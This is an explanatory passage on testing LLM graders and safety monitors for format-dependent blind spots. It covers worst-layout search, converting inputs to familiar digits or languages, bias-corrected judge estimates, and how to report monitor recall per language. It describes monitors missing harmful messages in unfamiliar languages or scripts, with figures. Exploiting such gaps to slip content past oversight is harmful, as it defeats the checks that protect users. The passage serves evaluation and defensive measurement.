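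The procedure uses Thompson sampling to find the worst layout. For a layout with r right answers in n attempts, a Beta(α + r, β + n − r) distribution describes which accuracies are plausible, where α and β represent the starting assumptions. The distribution is wide at first and narrows as n grows. At each step, the procedure draws one value at random from each layout's distribution, tests the layout with the lowest draw on a small batch of new questions, and updates that layout's distribution. Most of the tests therefore go to layouts that have scored badly or have been tested little. Searching 320 layouts with GPT-3.5 cost less than $10 per task on average.

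Fluri and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly modifies the most promising candidates, to look for chess positions with contradictory ratings. The algorithm found up to nine times as many as random search did.

The lowest score in a search over formats is partly bad luck. Suppose a grader is right 90% of the time in each of 50 formats, and the developer tests each format on a different sample of 200 cases. The lowest of the 50 scores will typically be about 85%, which looks like a gap. The developer should therefore test the worst format again on new cases. A search also covers only the formats its grammar can produce. Its results may not apply to another grader, because Sclar and colleagues found that how well a layout worked for one model correlated only weakly with how well it worked for another.

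### Converting everything to a familiar format

If a grader works well with ordinary digits, the obvious fix is to convert every case to them before grading. This works best when a program can do the conversion exactly. For example, a few lines of code can replace Tamil digits, so that the grader receives only 75 + 48 = 113.

Conversion can also remove information that the grader needs. If the question asked for an answer in Tamil digits, the grader can no longer check whether the answer complied. Converting a base-9 solution to decimal can make correct working look wrong. For example, "5 + 8 = 14, write 4 and carry 1" becomes "5 + 8 = 13, write 4 and carry 1". The correct conversion of 4.359 depends on whether the writer used the point as a decimal mark or a thousands separator, so the converter needs that information too.

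A program converts only the formats that its author expected. Slang, most languages and newly invented notations have to be converted by a model, which may have the same gap as the grader. Suppose a monitor has 95% recall in English and 40% in another language. If a translation model preserves the harmful meaning in 60% of harmful messages, and the monitor misses all the rest, translating first gives a recall of 57% (95% of 60%). That is better than 40%, but an operator who had tested the monitor only in English would expect 95%.

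A model may also correct an answer while copying it. If the correct answer is 123 and the model copies ௧௧௩ (113 in Tamil numerals) as 123, the grader will accept a wrong answer. No study cited here measures how often this happens.

A good way to check a model's conversions is to include two versions of each case in the paired test, one converted by a program or a fluent person and one converted by the model. The difference in the grader's accuracy between them shows how much accuracy is lost by using the model as the converter. Having the same model convert the text back is a poor check, because a model that reads ௮ (8) as 9 and also writes 9 as ௮ will reproduce the original even though the grader saw the wrong digit.

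An operator can also keep the original and grade both versions, sending a case to a person when the verdicts differ. This check runs on live cases and catches conversion errors that affect only one of the two verdicts. It doubles the amount of grading and, like any consistency check, misses cases where both verdicts are wrong.

### What a published reliability figure should state

A figure for a grader or monitor applies to the formats in which someone measured it. This matters even when the developer corrects for the grader's known errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) points out that the share of answers a judge accepts is generally a biased estimate of the share that are right. If the judge accepts a share p of all answers, accepts a share q₁ of the right ones and rejects a share q₀ of the wrong ones, the corrected estimate is

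(p + q₀ − 1) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)

Suppose a solver gets 80% of problems right in an unfamiliar format, where the judge accepts 70% of right answers (q₁) and rejects 70% of wrong ones (q₀). The judge then accepts 62% of the solver's answers, and the formula returns 80%. If the developer instead uses the judge's rates from the familiar format, say 95% for both, the formula returns 63%.

A similar error can occur when the format stays the same and the solver changes. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Gemma 4 31B judge biology answers. q₁ + q₀ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses, was 0.53 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.18 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. In one subject, using a single set of error rates for both solvers made the better solver look like the worse one, with high apparent confidence. Fiedler recommends measuring and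 reporting the rates for each solver, with confidence intervals. Evaluators should also do this for each format.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) asks for standard errors on every score and for paired differences when a report compares models. For a hypothetical monitor tested in two languages, a useful statement might read:

> Version 3, with reasoning on and a threshold of 0.7, flagged 190 of 200 harmful messages in English (95%, interval 91% to 97%) and 158 of the same 200 in Swahili (79%, interval 73% to 84%). It caught 34 messages only in English and 2 only in Swahili, so the gap was 16 points (interval 11 to 21). It also flagged 4 of 200 harmless messages in English and 11 in Swahili. Repeating the English test changed 5 verdicts. Fluent speakers translated the messages and checked the labels. The test did not cover other languages or messages in code or unusual scripts.

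A reader can use these counts to recalculate the overall recall for a different mix of languages, and can use the version and settings to check whether the figures still apply after an update. An operator whose users write in Tamil can see from the last sentence that the monitor needs another test.
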